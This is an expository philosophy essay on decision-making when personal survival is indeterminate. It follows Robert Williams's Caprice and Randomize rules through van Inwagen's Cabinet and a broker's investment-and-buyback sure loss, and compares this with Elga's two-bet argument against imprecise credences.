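# Sequential choice and sure loss when it is indeterminate whether one survives

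## What does it mean for survival to be indeterminate, and why does it matter for choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Its standard form assumes that every question bearing on the choice has an answer, even if the agent does not know it. Questions about one's own survival may be an exception. If a person expects a drastic change to her body or mind, there may be no fact about whether the person who exists afterwards will be her or somebody new. Her survival is then indeterminate. She must still decide, before the change, what to do for that later person's benefit and how much to give up for it.

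In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams developed a theory of such decisions. Roughly, it permits the agent to act either as someone who will survive or as someone whose life is about to end. Each choice looks harmless on its own, but a sequence of them can lose her money. Acting as a survivor, she might pay for something that only the later person will enjoy. Then, acting as someone whose life is about to end, she might sell it back for half the price. She has now lost money whether or not she survives, and she would have been better off refusing the first deal. Philosophers call this a sure loss. In 2010 Adam Elga had used a similar series of bets to argue against the view that a rational person's degrees of belief may be imprecise, and Williams discusses the parallel.

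### The Cabinet

Peter van Inwagen argued that survival can be indeterminate in his book *Material Beings* (1990), in a passage that Williams quotes at length. A pin in the finger does not end a life, but he thinks that being blown to bits by a bomb does, even if God puts the bits back together straight afterwards. Between these cases are increasingly radical disruptions, and it seems reasonable to suppose that some of them neither definitely end a life nor definitely continue it. Van Inwagen called these "indeterminate adventures". He holds that a person survives if and only if her life does, and he expected hardly anyone to agree. But he thought that anyone who takes people to be complex material organisms, even without sharing that view, would find it hard to deny that such adventures could happen.

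In some cases, it would be unclear whether any person exists afterwards. The more useful cases for a theory of choice are those in which one person definitely exists before and one definitely exists after, and it is indeterminate only whether they are the same person. Van Inwagen's imaginary machine, the Cabinet, produces such cases. A person called Alpha enters it, and later a person walks out, whom the onlookers name Omega. The operator has set the dials so that it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Each philosopher can fill in what happens inside. Someone who thinks that people last as long as their memories and character do can imagine that the machine wipes out some of these and keeps others.

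Some philosophers deny that identity could ever be indeterminate, and Gareth Evans gave the best-known argument for this in 1978. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Then Alpha has the property of being indeterminately identical with Omega. Omega lacks that property, since it is determinate that Omega is Omega. But if Alpha has a property that Omega lacks, Alpha is not Omega, and the matter was not indeterminate after all. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, rejects the premise that Omega lacks the property. He argues that if Alpha has some property, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, then it cannot be determinately true that Omega lacks the property, so nobody can justifiably assert the premise. Van Inwagen admits that he cannot prove this, but says he does not have to, because Evans was the one who set out to prove something. David Lewis pointed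 out that the argument also works only if each name definitely picks out one thing. Williams's theory of choice does not depend on who is right, because it is neutral on whether the indeterminacy lies in the world or in language.

### Sharpenings

Williams draws on supervaluationism, a family of philosophical theories, to reason about claims that have no settled truth value. For example, some colour patches between red and orange are borderline, and a speaker could draw the line between red and not-red at many places among them without misusing the word. Each place gives a complete and consistent assignment of true or false to every claim about the patches, which Williams calls a sharpening. He rules out any assignment that makes "Alpha is human" false, and any that counts one patch as red but not a redder one. Many assignments remain, and nothing singles out one of them as correct.

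A claim is determinately true if it is true on all the sharpenings, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. "Alpha is Omega" is therefore indeterminate, but "Either Alpha is Omega or he is not" is determinately true, because one half or the other is true on each sharpening. The same reasoning applies to sure losses. If Alpha ends up poorer on every sharpening where he is Omega and on every sharpening where he is not, then it is determinately true that he ends up poorer, even though it is indeterminate whether he survives.

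Indeterminacy also comes in degrees. Where there are finitely many sharpenings,

degree of determinacy of a claim = (number of sharpenings on which it is true) ÷ (number of all sharpenings).

A borderline patch close to clear red counts as red on most ways of drawing the line, or "sharpenings", so "this patch is red" has a high degree of determinacy. Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many sharpenings, so Williams uses a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of sharpenings so that the set of all of them has size 1.

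A theory of Lewis's, which Williams (2014) sets out in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, illustrates how this works for survival. Roughly, on this theory, an earlier and a later person are the same if the psychological connections between them (memories, for example) are stronger than some threshold. No single number is the right threshold, and each acceptable number gives one sharpening. Suppose that the acceptable thresholds are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and that the connection between Alpha and Omega has strength 0.65. Then "Alpha survives" is true on two of the four sharpenings, and its degree of determinacy is 0.5. These degrees have the same mathematical structure as probabilities, but supervaluationists disagree about whether anyone should use them as probabilities when deciding what to believe or do.

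### The broker's offer

People care about their own future in a special way. They fear pain tomorrow because it will be theirs, and it is hard to see how this fear applies when survival is indeterminate. In *The Self and the Future*, Bernard Williams (1970) imagined a man who expects torture tomorrow, after changes to his memory and character so thorough that it is a borderline question whether the victim will be him. Williams wrote that being told this is "something which, it seems, I can do nothing with". He contrasted it with being told that one person out of five, perhaps oneself, will be hurt. A mixture of fear and hope is appropriate then, because the victim will turn out either to be oneself or not. In the borderline case, no such fact will emerge. If the man imagines the pain as his own, he implicitly answers yes to a question that has no answer, and if he decides that he cannot imagine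 it as his own, he seems to answer no.

Robert Williams turns this puzzle about fear into one about choice, with an example adapted from Bernard Williams's paper. Alpha knows that he will soon enter the Cabinet. A broker offers him an investment in which Alpha pays 100 dollars now and Omega receives thousands. Alpha had meant to spend the money on a party before he goes in. He would invest at once if he were certain that he was Omega, but would spend the money on the party if he were certain that he was not.

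The example assumes that Alpha is wholly selfish, though he cares about his future as well as his present, so he will not invest out of kindness to Omega. It also assumes that what matters to him in survival is identity, so Omega's riches are worth having, to Alpha, if and only if Omega is Alpha. Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that identity matters in this way. He argued that the question "would it still be me?" need not have a definite answer or any great importance, and that identity over time is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. Someone who followed Parfit would ask how strongly Omega is connected to Alpha psychologically and scale his concern to match. That question can have a good answer in the Cabinet, so the puzzle would not arise. Williams stipulates that Alpha does not think this way, and believes that the rest of us do not either.

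Williams assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good Alpha considers it. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet contributes −100. Further years of life add 100, riches add 100 and the party adds 10. If Alpha invests and is Omega, for instance, the total utility is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | long life, riches, no party: +100 | short life, no riches, no party: −100 |
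| Reject | long life, party, no riches: +10 | short life, party, no riches: −90 |

Suppose first that the makers of the Cabinet also sell a machine that runs on chance. Half the time its occupant passes through unscathed. The other half, it destroys him and builds a person who is definitely someone else. Anyone facing this machine can use the standard rule of decision theory, which is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest total. The total is the act's expected utility:

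Invest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Reject: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

So Alpha should invest at even odds, and at any other chance of survival above one in ten, because he gains 90 by investing if he survives and loses 10 if he does not. But he needs a probability of survival, or at least a range of probabilities, to decide.

When Alpha faces the original Cabinet, the four outcomes and his preferences are the same as before, so Williams keeps the same four numbers. (One might object that extra years are worth less to a person after the Cabinet has tampered with his mind. Williams replies that the exact figures do not matter, and that one can add compensations to the story, such as the loss of some traumatic memories.) But Alpha no longer has the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 with which to combine the two columns. Even if he knew where every particle of Omega's body will be, he would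 have no ground for giving the left-hand column more weight than the right, or the same weight. The expected utilities of 0 and −40 applied only to the machine that ran on chance, and he has no others to replace them.

### A set of beliefs and desires

It is tempting to write 0.5 above each column anyway and carry on. Williams's account of what Alpha should believe explains why he does not allow this. Suppose that Alpha has ordinary credences, or degrees of belief, about the precise physical facts. A complete way for those facts to be is a possible world, and c(w) is his credence in world w. The physical facts alone do not settle whether he survives in w, but the facts together with a sharpening do. For each sharpening s there is then a natural degree of belief in any claim q, which is the total credence Alpha gives to the worlds where q is true on s:

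Pₛ(q) = Σ c(w) × vₛ(q, w)

Here vₛ(q, w) is 1 if q is true at w on sharpening s and 0 if q is false, and the sum runs over all worlds.

If Alpha is certain that he will enter the Cabinet and that Omega will come out, his degree of belief in his own survival is 1 on the sharpenings where he is Omega and 0 on the others, so it is 0.5 on none of them. Suppose instead that Alpha is only half confident that he will enter the Cabinet, because he may be having a bad dream, in which case he will certainly survive. The formula now yields 1 on some sharpenings and 0.5 on the rest. Someone who treated the indeterminacy as another 50-50 chance would average these to 0.75. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, discusses a case with the same numbers, about a patch of uncertain colour in a bag, and concludes that 0.75 is definitely wrong, because it is the wrong degree of belief on every sharpening.

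Alpha's desires also vary between sharpenings. On those where Alpha is Omega, Alpha gets what he wants if Omega gets rich, while on the others the money goes to a stranger and adds no utility. Each sharpening yields a pair consisting of a probability function and a utility function, and Williams represents Alpha's state of mind by the set of all these pairs. One column of the broker's table covers the sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega, and the other covers those on which he is not. The numbers in each column are the expected utilities that result from the corresponding pairs. Investing is better by 90 in one column and worse by 10 in the other.

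Philosophers and statisticians already had a model of belief with this structure, the theory of imprecise credences, which Isaac Levi among others defended. It represents a person's state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The usual reason for adopting the model is that evidence can be thin. Someone who has watched a fair coin land a hundred times has good grounds for a credence of 0.5 in heads, but someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias does not. The model can represent this difference by assigning the second person every value from 0 to 1.

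Alpha has a set rather than a single number because there is no fact about whether he survives. The person with the unfamiliar coin could replace her set with a single number if she learned the bias, but Alpha keeps his even though he already has all the evidence there is. Her set also contains all the values between 0 and 1, while his set for the claim that he survives contains only 0 and 1. Levi's theory requires the set to include every mixture of its members. Williams drops this requirement as ad hoc for indeterminacy, because a mixture such as 0.5 need not correspond to any way of settling who Omega is.

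In both models, when some members of the set favour one act and some favour another, the set alone does not determine which act is rational, so the theory needs a further rule for choosing. Williams starts with a permissive rule called Caprice and adds a second, Randomize, which makes the choice a matter of chance.

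## What may an agent do in a single choice if no fact settles whether she survives?

Williams begins with what Alpha might do if he faced the broker many times. A single choice would reveal little, because someone who invests today may be following a fixed policy or may have picked at random. So Williams imagines the broker making the offer to duplicates of Alpha, or to Alpha himself with his memory wiped after every choice, and sometimes changing the size of Omega's prize. Four patterns could emerge:

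- Universal acceptance: Alpha always invests, whatever the prize.
- Universal rejection: Alpha never invests, whatever the prize.
- Threshold: Alpha rejects every prize below a certain size and accepts every prize above it.
- Inconstancy: even when the prize stays the same, Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes does not.

A person facing the machine that runs on chance would invest only when the riches were worth more than some threshold. At even odds of survival, the threshold is 20, twice the value of the party, because above it investing has the higher expected utility. Williams explores inconstancy as a response to the Cabinet, though it would be natural to give Alpha advice similar to that for the chance machine. He says he aims to build a model of the mind on which inconstancy would be rational, not to prove it the right response. To explain why anyone should take this pattern seriously,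 he sketches an argument that eliminates the other three.

### Eliminating the alternatives

The argument relies on the assumption that Alpha should care about Omega's welfare if and only if Omega is Alpha. Suppose that Alpha ought to reject every offer, however large the prize. Then it seems he ought to ignore Omega's welfare, so Omega is not Alpha. If Alpha ought to accept every offer, similar reasoning implies that Omega is Alpha. If the premises are determinately true, so is the conclusion. But the operator set the dials so that neither conclusion would be determinately true, so neither policy can be the right one.

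This works only if rejecting every offer amounts to ignoring Omega, but an agent can reject every offer and still care about Omega. Suppose Alpha is a pessimist who compares acts by their worst outcomes. He never invests, because the worst outcome is −100 if he invests and −90 if he rejects. Now suppose the broker threatens to torture Omega unless Alpha gives up the party money, and that the torture would subtract 200 from Alpha's utility if he is Omega. The worst outcome of refusing is now a long life with a party and torture, at −190, while the worst outcome of paying is still −100, so Alpha pays. He therefore rejected the investments out of caution, not because he considered Omega a stranger.

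Williams argues in his paper on nonclassical minds that someone who thinks identity matters can best make sense of the threshold pattern in one of two ways. She can treat the case as ordinary ignorance, like epistemicists, who hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. Or she can adopt a theory on which truth comes in degrees. On his view, philosophers who accept neither option, including many supervaluationists, should give up the threshold and are left with inconstancy. Williams presents this conclusion as conditional on a large and unsettled dispute about vagueness. He is also wary of extending it, since he thinks indeterminacy may call for different responses in different subjects.

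The elimination gives some reason to doubt that rationality requires any of the constant patterns. But it does not show that a person who follows one is irrational, and the first of Williams's two rules allows all of them.

### Caprice

Williams takes the name and the idea of Caprice from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. An isolated act is permissible just in case it is best on at least one sharpening. More exactly, writing EUₛ for expected utility on sharpening s:

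act a is permissible if and only if, for some s, EUₛ(a) ≥ EUₛ(b) for every available act b

Investing is best on the sharpenings where Alpha is Omega and rejecting is best on the others, so Caprice permits both.

The rule's ban on acts that are not best on any sharpening has wide support. It is hard to see what could recommend such an act, and many theories of choice with imprecise credences also forbid them. The rule is more contentious in permitting any act that is best on even one sharpening. Isaac Levi, for instance, used the same test to draw up a shortlist and then, roughly, picked the act on it with the best worst case, which would require Alpha to reject. Williams suggests that Caprice alone could determine which acts are permissible, with a rule like Levi's used for narrower criticisms. An agent who ignored Levi's rule might then be reckless without having done anything impermissible.

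Caprice permits an agent to be inconstant but does not predict that he will be. Alpha could settle on the sharpenings where he survives and invest every time. He could be the pessimist who always rejects, or an optimist who compares acts by their best outcomes and always accepts. He could even act as if he will survive whenever the prize exceeds a certain sum and as if he will not whenever it is smaller, which would produce a threshold. Each of these choices would be best on some sharpening, so Caprice permits them all. Williams wanted a theory that excludes these regular patterns, so he added a second rule.

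### Randomize

Randomize requires the agent to choose at random, with chances equal to the share of sharpenings that favour each act:

chance of choosing a = measure of the set of sharpenings on which a is best

(If two acts tie for best on some sharpenings, Williams assigns the weight of those sharpenings to the pair, and if the pair comes up the agent may do whichever she likes.)

In the example with four acceptable thresholds for survival, Alpha is Omega on two of the four sharpenings, so he should invest with probability one half. If his psychological connection with Omega were strong enough to meet three of the thresholds, the probability would be three quarters.

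Under Randomize, a degree of determinacy affects the choice differently from a probability. A man with a one-in-twenty chance of surviving the machine that runs on chance should reject the broker's offer, because the odds are too poor for the prize. If it is true to degree one twentieth that Alpha survives the Cabinet, then under Randomize he accepts the same offer one time in twenty. The size of the prize doesn't change this frequency as long as the riches are worth more than the party, so Alpha is as likely to turn down a fortune for Omega as a prize that barely covers the cost of the investment. This follows from refusing to weigh one column against the other, and many people will see it as a reason to weigh them.

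Choosing at random is different from choosing to flip a coin. Williams illustrates this with a person who wants two cupcakes equally and can eat only one. The sensible advice is to pick one at random. This is better read as telling her to take a cupcake without having been disposed beforehand to take that one. Randomness then describes how she chooses, as speed or confidence might, not what she chooses. If the advice meant that she should flip a coin, it would add a third option with the same expected utility as the other two, and she would have a three-way tie to break. The difference matters little for the cupcakes, since flipping a coin does no harm, but Caprice would forbid Alpha to let a coin decide whether he invests, because on every sharpening one of the two acts is better than the coin flip.

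### The ban on compromise

Caprice can also rule out acts that look like prudent compromises. Williams gives the example of a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Suppose, for illustration, that the expensive treatment costs 40 and is worth 100 to a living patient, while the cheap one costs 5 and is worth 60. A dead patient gains nothing from either. The last column gives the expected utilities for a doctor who is simply unsure whether the patient is alive, at even odds.

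| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| Cheap treatment | +55 | −5 | +25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, a doctor who is uncertain in the ordinary way about whether the patient is alive should choose the cheap treatment if the probability of life is between about 8 and 87 per cent. This treatment gives most of the benefit if the patient is alive and wastes little money if the patient is dead.

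If the patient's state is indeterminate and the doctor knows all the physical facts, the last column does not apply. The expensive treatment is best on the sharpenings where the patient is alive, and doing nothing is best on the others. The cheap treatment comes second in both columns, so Caprice forbids it and leaves the doctor to choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and doing nothing. Williams accepts this, writing that "action under indeterminacy does not tolerate compromise".

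The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks this is a mistake, and objects with cases in which hedging seems reasonable. In one, a device threatens a hamster, and the owner can pay fifty cents or fifty dollars to disarm the device. To put figures on a case of this kind, suppose that the device will kill the hamster only if some borderline claim is true, that the fifty-cent method works nine times in ten, and that the fifty-dollar method always works. The owner values the hamster's life at 600 dollars. If the claim is true, the fifty-cent method has an expected cost of 60.50 dollars (a tenth of 600, plus the fifty cents), so the fifty-dollar method is better. If the claim is false, it is best to pay nothing. Caprice therefore allows the owner to spend fifty dollars or nothing, but forbids her to spend fifty cents, which is surely what most people would do.

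Moss takes another case from Weatherson, in which the agent can have 45 cents for certain or either of two bets on marbles that pay one dollar if won. Suppose that exactly one of the bets will pay, and that her state of belief contains every credence from 0 to 1 that it will be the first. At a credence of x, the first bet is worth x dollars to her and the second is worth 1 − x dollars. At least one bet is therefore always worth 50 cents or more, so the 45 cents is never the best option. Yet someone with no idea which bet will pay might reasonably want the sure money.

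Moss's alternative also lets the agent act on an intermediate credence in an indeterminate claim, between certainty that it is true and certainty that it is false, and on different degrees of risk aversion. An owner with a credence of 0.5 that the hamster is in danger would assign an expected cost of 30.50 dollars to the cheap method, 50 to the expensive one and 300 to doing nothing, so she could spend her fifty cents. Intermediate credences alone do not help with the marbles, because the 45 cents has a lower expected value than one of the bets at every value of x. But the agent may still take the 45 cents if she is risk-averse enough to value an even chance of a dollar at less than that.

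A theory can also permit compromise without assigning intermediate credences. The *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* describes the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The rule compares acts two at a time. The cheap treatment beats the expensive one if the patient is dead, and beats doing nothing if the patient is alive. Neither rival is better on every function, so the doctor may choose the cheap treatment. For the same reason, the rule permits the fifty-cent method and the certain 45 cents. Caprice forbids such compromises because it requires a permissible act to do at least as well as every rival on the same sharpening. The *Summary* criticizes maximality for permitting acts that are best on no function, but anyone who wants to allow hedging will probably see this as an advantage.

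In reply, Williams could reject the hamster owner's credence of 0.5 for the same reason that he rejects averaging across sharpenings. He could also set the marbles case aside, because that agent has too little evidence about an ordinary matter of fact, and Williams says that his theory of choice under indeterminacy should not be expected to settle what to do under other kinds of uncertainty.

He could also explain why hedging seems so natural. Doctors are rarely certain that a patient is a borderline case. Suppose the doctor is only half confident of this, and thinks that otherwise the patient is definitely dead. On the sharpenings that count borderline patients as alive, her credence that the patient is alive is 0.5, and the cheap treatment is best. So Caprice permits hedging when some ordinary uncertainty remains, and intuitions formed in such cases may mislead people about the case where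 the doctor is certain that the patient is borderline.

This last reply seems to me too weak for the hamster.

An owner who knew every physical fact, and knew that the claim was borderline, would still have good reason to think fifty cents well spent. Williams would have to say that she should pay either a hundred times as much or nothing. But Moss's rule needs an account of what it means to be half confident of something when no fact settles whether it is true.

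### Other rules for guidance

The same difficulty arises in ethics. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, considers someone who more or less promised Mary at a party that he would vote for her. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so it is indeterminate whether he made a promise. He now thinks her rival Fred has much better policies. If promises are binding, it is indeterminate whether he ought to vote for Mary, but he still needs advice he can act on. Williams surveys three kinds of theory that might provide this advice and picks the most promising version of each.

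Theories of the first kind treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, so the voter can follow whatever advice suits people who have forgotten what they said. Epistemicism is the best-known theory that would justify this. Timothy Williamson, its leading defender, says we don't know where a word's sharp boundaries lie because they shift with small changes in how people use the word. Williams objects that moral words do not seem to behave like this. If another community applied "permissible" to rather different acts, we would think it disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that it was talking about something else. He prefers a theory developed by Elizabeth Barnes, Ross Cameron and himself, which treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world and allows people to be uncertain about it in the ordinary way.

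Other theories revise classical logic or the classical account of truth. On some, an indeterminate claim is neither true nor false, and on others it is both. Williams argues that both kinds of theory can yield usable advice, but that the advice is too lax. Suppose someone has promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a fork that is borderline between blue and green. Surely she should bring the spoon, yet it is hard to explain on either kind of theory why the fork is not just as good. A theory on which truth comes in degrees does better, because it can support the advice to choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. But Williams warns that the corresponding advice for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to go wrong.

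Within supervaluationism, Williams advocates mind-making, in which the voter makes an arbitrary judgement about whether he promised, acts on it, and sticks to it when similar questions arise. The associated rule is that an agent may do anything that is not determinately impermissible. Williams defends this rule by arguing that no one who stays neutral can criticise the voter. A critic who blamed him for voting for Fred would have to assume that he did promise, and so take sides on a question that has no answer.

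The choice is still uncomfortable despite this immunity. The same process could just as easily have led the voter to the opposite judgement, so in his own view he did the right thing, but unreliably. Williams thinks this explains why such decisions are agonizing when the stakes are high. It also explains why one should bring the bower bird the spoon, even though the rule permits the fork too. A moral agent avoids unreliable ways of doing the right thing when she has a reliable one.

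Susanna Rinard doubts that a theory of choice has to classify every act as permissible or impermissible. In *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (2015), she applies supervaluationism to claims about permissibility. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in the agent's set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Applied to the broker's table, her rule makes it indeterminate whether Alpha may invest and whether he may reject, but determinate that he may do one or the other. The cheap treatment is still determinately impermissible, so her rule does not help those who want to hedge.

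Williams objects that this leaves the agent where she started, since she asked what to do when it is indeterminate what she ought to do, and the answer is that this is indeterminate. But in his 2014 paper he had already proposed a reading of Caprice on which it is indeterminate whether Alpha's choice is rational, and "permissible" means only that no neutral critic can fault it. He compared such acts to ones that the law has decriminalised, which go unpunished whether or not they remain illegal. Rinard and Williams can therefore agree that nothing settles whether Alpha would be rational to invest. Williams adds that investing and rejecting are both permissible in this weaker sense, while the cheap treatment is not, and he thinks that an agent who has to act can use this to narrow down her options.

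## How can permissible choices add up to a sure loss?

Caprice judges one choice at a time. A broker who makes two offers can therefore leave Alpha poorer without Alpha ever breaking the rule.

### The buyback

In Williams's example, Alpha accepts the investment and pays his 100 dollars. Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, the broker offers to return half the money if Alpha agrees to change the contract so that nobody gets any riches. Fifty dollars would pay for a mediocre party, which Williams values at 5, half as much as the party Alpha had planned.

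If Alpha is Omega, cancelling on these terms gives him a long life and a mediocre party, for a total utility of −100 + 100 + 5 = +5, while keeping the investment gives him +100. If he is not Omega, cancelling gives him −100 + 5 = −95 and keeping gives him −100. Cancelling therefore costs him a fortune on the sharpenings where he survives, but on the others the fifty dollars cost him nothing. Each act is best on some sharpening, so Caprice permits both.

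Alpha now has three possible courses of action:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the investment | +10 | −90 |
| Invest and keep | +100 | −100 |
| Invest and cancel | +5 | −95 |

In both columns, investing and then cancelling is worse by 5 than rejecting the investment. The only difference is that Alpha ends up with a mediocre party when he could have had a good one. His loss is therefore determinate, even though it is indeterminate whether he survives.

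On the sharpenings where Alpha is Omega, investing gains him 90 and cancelling then costs him 95. On the others, investing costs him 10 and cancelling recovers 5. Either way, he loses 5 in total. But Caprice lets him justify investing by the gain of 90 and cancelling by the gain of 5, although there is no sharpening on which he gets both. By the time he considers cancelling, he can no longer reject the first offer, so the rule does not compare investing and then cancelling with rejecting that offer.

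A person with a precise probability of survival would not invest and then cancel unless she changed her mind. Suppose she faces the machine that runs on chance and survives with probability p. She will invest only if p is at least one in ten. Once she has invested, the expected utility of cancelling is 5p − 95(1 − p) and that of keeping is 100p − 100(1 − p), so she will cancel only if p is at most one in twenty. No single value of p satisfies both conditions. She might still do both if she heard in between that the machine was faulty, but that news would explain the change, and Alpha has heard no such news.

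Under Caprice alone, the loss is merely possible. Randomize gives it a definite frequency. If Alpha survives on half the sharpenings, he invests half the time, and if he then chooses afresh he cancels in half of those cases. He therefore suffers the sure loss a quarter of the time. More generally, if his survival has degree of determinacy k, he invests with chance k and cancels with chance 1 − k, so

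chance of investing and then cancelling = k(1 − k)

The chance of investing and then cancelling is largest when k is one half. It is just under one in twenty at k = 0.95, and it falls to zero only when it is fully determinate whether one survives. Williams regards investing and then cancelling as uncontroversially impermissible, so he has to revise Randomize.

Williams does not think the case involves a contradiction. People are often permitted to do either of two things but not both. Someone may start a relationship with one person, or with another, but typically not with both at once. The buyback is more awkward because the two acts come one after the other. When Alpha considers cancelling, he knows that he has already invested, and Caprice still permits him to cancel, whereas starting the first relationship is what makes it wrong to start the second. Williams asks whether Alpha, in signing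 the second contract, does something permissible (accepting a buyback) or impermissible (investing and then accepting a buyback).

### Elga's two bets

The puzzle was already familiar from work on imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a person's credence should be exact even when her evidence seems to support only a range, because nobody can explain how a person whose credence covers a range should act. In his example, a stranger pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker considers how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. She has no statistics about such people and no theory of what they carry, so it is natural to think that any exact credence, such as 54 per cent, would be unwarranted, and that hers should cover a range, perhaps from 10 to 80 per cent.

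His argument uses two bets on a claim H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

A bookmaker offers an agent Bet A and, as soon as the agent has accepted or rejected it, Bet B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Her opinion about H does not change. Elga says that under these conditions any perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. She need not accept both, since someone who is almost certain of rain will expect to do better by taking Bet B alone. But if she rejects both, she gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her five dollars.

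Agents with precise credences always pass this test. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, goes through the calculation. If the agent's credence in H is x, then

expected value of Bet A = −10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 25x

expected value of Bet B = 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10

Bet A is worth accepting if x is below 0.6, and Bet B if x is above 0.4. Every number from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions, so she accepts at least one bet. She accepts both if x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

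Suppose that her credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8 and that she applies Caprice to each bet, using the credences in her range in place of sharpenings. At 0.8, Bet A has an expected value of −5 dollars, so she may reject it. At 0.1, Bet B has an expected value of −7.50 dollars, so she may reject that too. If she rejects both, she gives up a certain gain of five dollars, even though Caprice permits each choice.

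Her mistake resembles Alpha's. She used a high credence in rain to turn down the first bet and a low one to turn down the second, and no single credence supports both refusals. The ranges alone don't show this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the range of values that a set of probability functions gives to a claim leaves out some of the information in the set. If we think of the set as a committee, every member would take at least one of the bets, though they disagree about which.

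### Permissive, strict and global rules

Elga uses the bets to argue against imprecise credences. Anyone who defends such credences needs a rule of choice that forbids rejecting both bets. But the rule should also leave some freedom. For example, an agent whose credence runs from 10 to 80 per cent should be free to accept or reject Bet B when it is offered on its own. Elga sorts the possible rules into three kinds and argues that none is adequate.

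Permissive rules, such as Caprice applied separately to each bet, allow the agent to reject both. Elga finds this absurd, though he admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to picture someone doing it. Levi's theory allows both refusals on some of the value judgements it counts as rational, and he accepted this. He thought ruling it out would make people's judgements of probability too rigid over time. So the case against permissive rules depends on whether it is always irrational to incur a sure loss of this kind.

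Strict rules fix exactly how much each bet is worth to the agent. Elga's example is the midpoint rule, which requires the agent to use the middle of her range. Her range is 10 to 80 per cent, so she uses 45 per cent. Both bets then have a positive expected value, so she accepts both and gets her five dollars. But the rule also requires her to be willing to pay up to 45 dollars, and no more, for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the stranger's next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that her evidence was supposed to be too thin to support any exact number. If it cannot support a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly 45 dollars.

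Mahtani makes a related complaint. Someone who is exactly 50 per cent confident of a claim will reliably pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, refuse to pay 51, and waver only at 50. If her credence instead spans 10 to 80 per cent, Mahtani argues, she will typically waver at every price between 10 and 80 cents, and might easily have made the opposite choice with the same evidence and desires. The midpoint rule leaves no room for this wavering, which is a large part of the reason for thinking that people have imprecise credences at all.

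The midpoint rule has another defect. Elga had written that it makes people bet just as if they had precise probabilities, but Moss found a counterexample. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted the correction and added that the rule was even worse than he had claimed. Suppose that a bag contains one ball, which is red, white or blue, and that an agent with no idea of its colour has a credence covering the whole range from 0 to 1 for each colour. The midpoint is 0.5 for each, so the three add up to 1.5, whereas the probabilities of exclusive possibilities that exhaust the options must add up to 1. If she values each ticket on its own, she will pay 40 dollars for one that pays 100 if the ball is red, and the same for white and for blue. She has then spent 120 dollars on tickets that will pay her exactly 100 in total, so she is sure to lose 20 dollars.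 The rule does keep her from rejecting both of Elga's bets, because those involve only H and its negation, whose midpoints add up to 1.

A better strict rule would require her to pick one probability function from her set and always bet by it, which would prevent both kinds of loss. But Lennertz (2022) asks why that function would not then be her precise credal state. If she must act on it every time, the other functions in the set seem to play no role.

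The remaining option is a global rule, under which what an agent may choose depends on more than the present choice. Such a rule might make Bet B optional for someone who receives no other offer but required for someone who has just turned down Bet A. Elga rejects these rules too, because he thinks past choices should not matter to an agent once they no longer affect anything she cares about. He concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences.

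### The same bets in the Cabinet

A broker could put Alpha in the same position as Elga's agent with two deals, an investment and a loan. In the first, Alpha pays 10 dollars now and Omega receives 25 later. In the second, Alpha receives 15 dollars now and the lender later charges Omega 25. If each dollar that Alpha himself gains or loses counts as one unit of utility, the deals come out as follows:

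| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Investment only | +15 | −10 |
| Loan only | −10 | +15 |
| Both deals | +5 | +5 |
| Neither deal | 0 | 0 |

These are Elga's payoffs, with "Alpha is Omega" in place of H. The investment corresponds to Bet B and the loan to Bet A. Refusing the investment is best on the sharpenings where Alpha is not Omega, and refusing the loan is best on those where he is. So if Alpha applies Caprice to each deal separately, he may refuse both. Under Randomize, he refuses the investment with chance 1 − k and the loan with chance k. If the two choices are independent, he refuses both with chance k(1 − k), which is also his chance of losing money in the buyback.

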